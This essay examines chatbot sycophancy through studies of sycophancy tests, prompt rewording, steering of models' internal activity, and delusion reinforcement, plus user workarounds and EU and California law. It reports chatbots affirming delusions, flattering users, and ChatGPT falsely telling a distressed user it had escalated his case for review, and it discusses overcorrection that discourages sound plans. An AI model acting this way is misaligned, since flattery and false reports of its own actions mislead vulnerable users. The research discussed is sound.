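Anthropic tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the feedback button. Each new model received the first part of a conversation as though it had written the earlier replies itself, and an automated grader judged what it wrote next. This is a hard test because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. The training scenarios were all about relationships, but sycophancy also fell across personal guidance as a whole, so advice about jobs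 may have improved too.

Opus 4.7 also did better with the user who had asked whether their text messages were clingy. It said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This neither condemned the user nor simply reassured them.

Anthropic acknowledges that many things change between one model and the next, so it cannot say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. The choice of conversations may also have favoured the new model. If some of the failures were Opus 4.6's own, that model was being tested on conversations selected because it had failed in them, and even an equally sycophantic model would probably have done better. The test also used only conversations that had already gone wrong, so it does not show that the rate of sycophancy in ordinary relationship conversations fell by half.

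Tests of delusional conversations suggest that companies' choices affect how safely chatbots respond. 404 Media describes a study in which researchers gave several companies' models the same prompts from an invented user, Lee, who believed that reality was a computer simulation. The conversations lasted more than 100 turns. Newer versions of ChatGPT and Claude responded more safely than Grok and Gemini. The older GPT-4o did badly. According to Futurism, it suggested calling a paranormal investigator when Lee wondered whether something malevolent was in the mirror. A capable chatbot evidently does not have to validate users heavily, but one that handles a bizarre belief well could still approve a hasty resignation, because that sounds far more reasonable.

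### Turning statements into questions

Rewording a message takes much less work than retraining a model. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested how much wording affects sycophancy. The researchers took 40 yes-or-no questions with no settled answer, such as whether couples who share a mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of the same idea or its opposite. Some statements were plain, while others began with phrases such as "I believe" or "I am convinced". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also scored every reply for sycophancy from 0 to 15.

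Replies to questions scored close to zero for sycophancy. Replies to statements scored higher, and their scores rose as the user sounded more certain. Some of this gap probably comes from how the researchers measured sycophancy. Their scale includes excessive agreement, avoidance of disagreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question gives the model no opinion to agree with.

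The researchers then tried several ways to handle statements. In one, they instructed the model to respond "without being sycophantic". In another, they instructed it to rewrite the statement as a question and answer that. In a third, a separate model rewrote the statement, so the model that replied received only the question.

The paper reports each result as a coefficient in a statistical model, on a logarithmic scale. The difference between two coefficients gives the change in the odds of a more sycophantic score:

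odds with the instruction ÷ odds without it = exp(coefficient with − coefficient without)

For the plain instruction, this is exp(0.51 − 1.13) ≈ 0.54, so the odds fell by about 46%.

| Method | Coefficient | Change in the odds of a higher sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.13 | – |
| "Without being sycophantic" | 0.51 | 46% lower |
| The same model rewrites the statement as a question | 0.16 | 62% lower |
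| A separate model rewrites it first | −0.55 | 81% lower |

Rewriting statements in the third person, with "the user believes" in place of "I believe", helped much less, lowering the odds by about 21% by the same calculation.

These are large relative changes to mostly low scores, as at least half of all replies scored 0 or 1. The experiment used single, artificial messages about hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and none about work. Dubois and colleagues also warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what a user meant, make replies evasive, or remove comfort from people who need it. They suggest exceptions for when someone explicitly wants reassurance.

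In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) tested six models and also found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Making the model consider what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better. This reduced sycophancy almost to zero, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. For the payroll officer, the model would consider what it would have written if she had been leaning towards staying. If it would have supported that just as warmly, its support for resigning is very weak evidence that she should resign.

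### The resignation question rewritten

The payroll officer's original message already ends with a question. Making only that question neutral would leave her claim about the manager in place, and it would not tell the chatbot anything about her money. A better version could read:

> A payroll officer has covered two vacant posts for four months and is exhausted. She has £12,000 in savings, spends £3,000 a month and has no job offer. She has not seen a doctor, asked about a transfer or told her manager how bad things are, and she does not know whether he has asked for replacements. She could resign now, take sick leave, ask for a transfer, or stay while she looks for another job. What are the main arguments for and against each option, and which missing facts matter most?

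Writing in the third person is probably the least helpful change. The new message also states something she does not know instead of judging her manager, and it gives the chatbot four options to compare instead of one. It includes her savings and living costs, so the chatbot can work out that her money would last four months. No experiment has compared these two messages, but the new one makes it harder for the chatbot to choose examples that fit what she already believes.

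Someone who can write this message has already done much of the thinking she needs help with, and on a bad evening she is far more likely to send the first message. A chatbot could instead ask two or three short questions before it gives a view, starting with how long her savings would last and whether she could take sick leave. Answering these takes much less effort than planning a balanced prompt.

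### Correcting the model's guess about the user

A chatbot may agree too readily because it treats a request for advice as a request for reassurance. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, asked models to list what a user might be feeling or seeking. Given a message from someone who had not been invited to a friend's wedding, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, rated "hurt and seeking validation" as the most likely description. In the datasets on personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' answers.

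The researchers then looked for patterns of internal activity that went with these guesses in two Llama models. While a model was writing a reply, they could strengthen or weaken one of the patterns:

adjusted activity = original activity + α × pattern

A negative α weakens the guess that, for example, the user wants emotional support. This made replies less validating and less vague. It was harder to stop the models from accepting the user's framing of the situation. Strengthening the guess that the user wanted information or practical help reduced this only slightly. Accepting the user's framing is the most important problem in the payroll officer's case, because much of the harm could come from accepting that her manager does not care.

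Strengthening the guess that the user wanted objectivity had the unexpected effect of making replies more hedged. A model may treat objectivity as not taking a position, so someone who asks for an objective view could get a list of considerations with no indication of which ones matter.

The adjustments did little damage to the general quality of replies, as scored by another model. Within the normal range, the largest drop was about 10%, compared with more than 50% when the researchers targeted sycophancy directly. However, the scoring model is a preference model, so it may score agreeable replies higher. The adjustments also had little effect on agreement with factual errors, perhaps because changing a guess about the user cannot supply missing knowledge.

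Cheng and colleagues also argue that models misjudge what people want from them. For messages that hinted at a wish for validation, participants chose reassurance or emotional support as the main aim in 94% of cases when they thought of the message as addressed to a person, but in 58% when they thought of it as addressed to an AI system. For posts from r/AmITheAsshole, the figures were 68% and 54%.

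The two groups may have differed partly because one judged what someone else was seeking, while the other imagined asking the question themselves and said what they would expect. Even from AI, more than half expected some form of comfort, so a model that always assumed people wanted facts would also often be wrong. The researchers suggest letting users see and change the model's guesses. A simpler version would ask whether the user wants to talk about the week or work out what to do, which even a tired person can answer.

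### Why corrections fade

A chatbot may accept a correction and then return to its old behaviour. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) describes small experiments with simulated users who held delusional beliefs. The chatbot openly disagreed with the user when it was told to be honest, or told that its replies had made the user more confident. Within a few turns, models including DeepSeek and Qwen were affirming the beliefs again, even though models could criticise the same claims correctly when they were given them outside the conversation.

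Luthra suspects that a model keeps following its own earlier replies, so that one correction cannot outweigh a long record of agreement. He has not tested this, and he ran most of the experiments on one model, Claude Haiku 5.5. But Anthropic's stress test relies on the same tendency. If he is right, the payroll officer would do better to start a new conversation than to ask for honesty after an hour of sympathy. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations might carry the agreement into the new one, so she would also need to turn off its memory.

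Repeated corrections may last longer than a single one. *AI Psychosis* (2026) tested chatbots on simulated users, which were language models that each imitated five Reddit posts by real people. Giving the chatbot an up-to-date score for how much delusional language the user's messages contained slowed the growth of that language. But a real person might react to a suddenly sceptical chatbot by leaving or switching to a more agreeable one. A similar score would be harder to design for someone considering resignation, because wanting to leave a bad job isn't a symptom.

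### What users do about flattery

Many people have noticed that chatbots agree too readily and have found ways around it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts and comments by about 54,000 users of the forum r/ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users tested ChatGPT by proposing ideas they knew were bad. One user planning a start-up found that it supported weak business logic every time. Others asked the same question in a different tone, pretended to be someone else, or compared the answer with one from another company's chatbot.

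Users' remedies resemble the methods researchers have tested. One user stopped asking whether bananas might have caused an allergic reaction and instead asked about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, so that the question did not reveal which answer they hoped for. Others asked what they were overlooking. Some wrote permanent instructions in ChatGPT's settings telling it to challenge poor reasoning, and several thought saying what to do worked better than listing what to avoid. Some learnt to skip over ChatGPT's compliments, which saves time but leaves one-sided advice unchanged.

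These accounts show what people try, but Noshin and colleagues did not test whether it works. Their estimates of how common each reaction was are also very rough. They searched for posts using 73 keywords, including "letter", "press" and "somewhat" as well as "sycophancy", so they probably collected many irrelevant posts. People who discuss ChatGPT on Reddit are also more likely than most to know that its settings can be changed.

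Knowing about the problem may not be enough. In the survival-ranking experiment, people who learnt to watch for agreement did not produce better final rankings. Most of the strategies also depend on the user wanting to hear an objection, but the payroll officer is hoping to be told she can stop.

Permanent instructions are more promising for her, because she could write them on a good day. She might tell the chatbot that if she talks about resigning, it should ask about her savings, her sick leave and what her friend from the office thinks before it gives an opinion. The instruction would still apply when she was too tired to think of it, and it would not override her wishes, since she wrote it. She could delete it on a bad evening, but she would have to do so deliberately.

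### Breaks and other people

Reliance needs different remedies from agreement, because someone can depend on a chatbot even when its advice is balanced. Noshin and colleagues propose optional timers, scheduled breaks and a display of when and how long a person chats. They note that research on similar tools for phones and social media has found mixed results. They also want users to control these tools. This respects people's choices, but those who don't recognise their dependence may never switch the tools on.

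Time is also a poor measure of dependence. If the payroll officer used a chatbot for ten minutes a night, she would never see a reminder that appears after an hour. A more useful prompt for her would respond to what she was doing, for example by mentioning that this was the fifth evening she had asked whether to resign.

A chatbot can also encourage people to talk to someone else. Anthropic found that 22% of people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned having sought help elsewhere, including from family, friends and professionals. Others may have done so without mentioning it. A suggestion like "Consider talking to someone you trust" is easy to ignore, particularly for someone who feels she has already talked enough. It can also hurt someone who has nobody to call or cannot afford a therapist.

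A specific suggestion might work better. If the payroll officer has mentioned her friend, the chatbot could suggest asking the friend whether the manager has tried to fill the posts, and offer to help write the message. The friend would then provide information the chatbot does not have, and the officer would not feel that the chatbot was getting rid of her. Researchers could test this by giving half of a chatbot's users such a suggestion and checking a week later how many had contacted the person they had mentioned.

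### Referral in a crisis

When someone shows signs of delusion or may harm themselves, a chatbot needs to do more than give balanced advice. In experiments reported by Columbia Magazine, psychiatrists at Columbia University send chatbots messages with clear signs of delusional thinking. Amandeep Jutla, who oversees the work, thinks a chatbot should gently pause the conversation, explain that it is neither a person nor a therapist, and direct the user to a helpline or other mental health service. The chatbots responded appropriately about half the time, and just as often praised the delusions and offered advice on acting on them.

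Referral also fails if the help does not exist. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, who had come to believe that he had made a great mathematical discovery. When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. It replied that it would escalate the conversation for internal review and that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag. Adler describes these as false promises. Someone who believes them may stop looking for real help.

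When Adler ran OpenAI's own safety tools on the transcripts, they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, so OpenAI could have detected at least some conversations of this kind. Deciding how to respond is harder. A company could switch to a more cautious model or show a helpline number without any employee reading the messages, but human review would intrude on conversations that people believe are private.

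None of this is likely to apply to the payroll officer, and most of it shouldn't. She is tired and angry, and if she asked about her job and got a helpline number, she could feel that the chatbot had not listened. If she wrote that she could not see a reason to go on, the chatbot would be right to give her the number.

### Forum rules on AI replies

Forums can require members to label replies that a chatbot wrote. Labels would take no effort from an exhausted reader, but they depend on members being honest. University of Zurich researchers posted unlabeled chatbot replies on r/ChangeMyView despite such a rule, and moderators cannot rely on AI detectors to find unlabeled replies.

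Labels also have a limited effect on people who read them. In the experiments on imagined conflicts, advice influenced participants just as much when they thought it came from AI. A label can still help readers see that three similar replies may all come from one chatbot, and that nobody is speaking from experience.

A rule against invented experience may be more useful than a general ban on chatbots. Members could use a chatbot to make a reply clearer or kinder, but could not post "I resigned and never regretted it" unless that had happened. People who find writing difficult, such as some members of the ADHD forum, could still get help. The rule might keep well-meaning members from pasting a chatbot's reply without noticing that it includes made-up personal experience, though it would not stop someone determined to deceive.

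### The European Union's ban on manipulation

Researchers who measured chatbots' effects on people in conflicts called sycophancy "a distinct and currently unregulated category of harm", according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. Existing laws cover some harmful conversations, but ordinary agreement rarely meets their conditions.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI altogether, and its bans have applied since February 2025. They cover AI systems of any kind, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The ban on manipulation applies only if all of these conditions hold:

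- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The techniques aim to distort someone's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

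Suppose the payroll officer resigns after a chatbot tells her she is right to go, and then runs out of money. The harm may well be significant, but it would be much harder to show that she would otherwise have stayed, since she raised the idea herself. The word "purposefully" is another obstacle, because a developer that trains a chatbot on users' approval may make it flatter people without intending to mislead anyone. A chatbot character that falsely claims to be a licensed therapist fits the ban better, because the claim is plainly deceptive.

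A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability. It applies even without a manipulative technique, but the system must still materially distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to cause it. The vulnerability must also arise from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. Exhaustion after four months of overwork isn't obviously any of these. Long-term unemployment or severe poverty would fit better, as would a lasting mental illness that counts as a disability. The law therefore treats vulnerability largely as membership of a group, but the payroll officer may be vulnerable this week and not the next.

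### California's law on companion chatbots

California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, regulates companion chatbots. It defines these as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes chatbots that companies use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Depending on how courts read the definition, it could cover a general assistant that remembers its users and talks about their feelings, because such an assistant is not used only for work.

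Operators must tell users they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might otherwise mistake it for a human. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and the procedure must include referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must by default suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for damages.

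The crisis procedure protects adults as well as children, but none of these duties requires a chatbot to disagree with a bad plan. The payroll officer already knows she is talking to software, and because she is an adult, the law does not entitle her to a reminder to take a break.

Requiring companies to test models for sycophancy before release and publish the results would be more practical than outlawing excessive agreement. Such a law would be hard to write, because a regulator reading a transcript may not know enough about the user to tell whether "yes, resign" is excessive. A testing requirement would have addressed one clear failure in the GPT-4o episode, since none of OpenAI's required tests measured sycophancy.

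### The risk of overcorrection

A chatbot that agrees less often does not necessarily give better advice. Suppose 100 people ask whether to resign, and 60 of them have a sound plan. The table compares three chatbots.

| Chatbot | Sound plans endorsed | Unsound plans endorsed | Share of endorsed plans that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses 95% of all plans | 57 of 60 | 38 of 40 | 60% |
| Endorses 50% of all plans | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 60% |
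| Endorses 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones | 54 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 82% |

The second chatbot endorses 18 fewer bad plans than the first, but it also withholds support from 27 more people with good plans. Some of those 27 people may stay in jobs that are making them ill. The second chatbot's endorsements are also no more informative, because they still do not depend on whether the plan is sound. Only the third chatbot gives better advice than the first, which it could do only by finding out more about people's circumstances.

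A test that counts only agreement would rank the second chatbot above the third, because the second endorses 50 plans and the third endorses 66. Developers therefore need test cases in which the user is right. Anthropic's grader checks whether praise is proportionate to merit, which should catch some overcorrection, but it also rewards willingness to push back. Separately counting the sound plans a model discouraged would show whether it pushes back too much.

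### Warmth and the right to choose encouragement

Some people would lose something valuable if chatbots became colder. Noshin and colleagues found users who credited ChatGPT's validation with helping them recognise abuse, cope with trauma or manage a crisis, and some considered it life-saving. One self-described mental health practitioner valued GPT-4o for telling people how much courage it had taken to ask for help. Other users complained when ChatGPT became cold. These accounts cannot show that validation improved anyone's health, but dismissing people's feelings can clearly make distress worse.

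Developers may be able to make chatbots both comforting and honest. In the experiments on conflicts, a warm tone by itself made no significant difference to people's judgments, so making a chatbot cold would remove comfort and probably not improve decisions.

Paternalism is a harder objection. Adults are free to seek out friends who encourage them, and in a blind test more people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot than with either alternative. If the payroll officer has thought about her savings, decided to leave and wants help with the letter, a chatbot that keeps questioning her treats her as incapable. It should tell her once about any serious risk she seems to have missed, and then write the letter.

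Respecting a choice is easier when the person knows what they are choosing. Someone who selects a mode labelled "encouraging" can discount its praise. But many users of flattering chatbots think they are getting an objective opinion, and finding out later can be painful. In Noshin and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed. Learning that the praise was indiscriminate left the user unable to tell whether the project was good. The user felt foolish, lost all motivation and gave it up.
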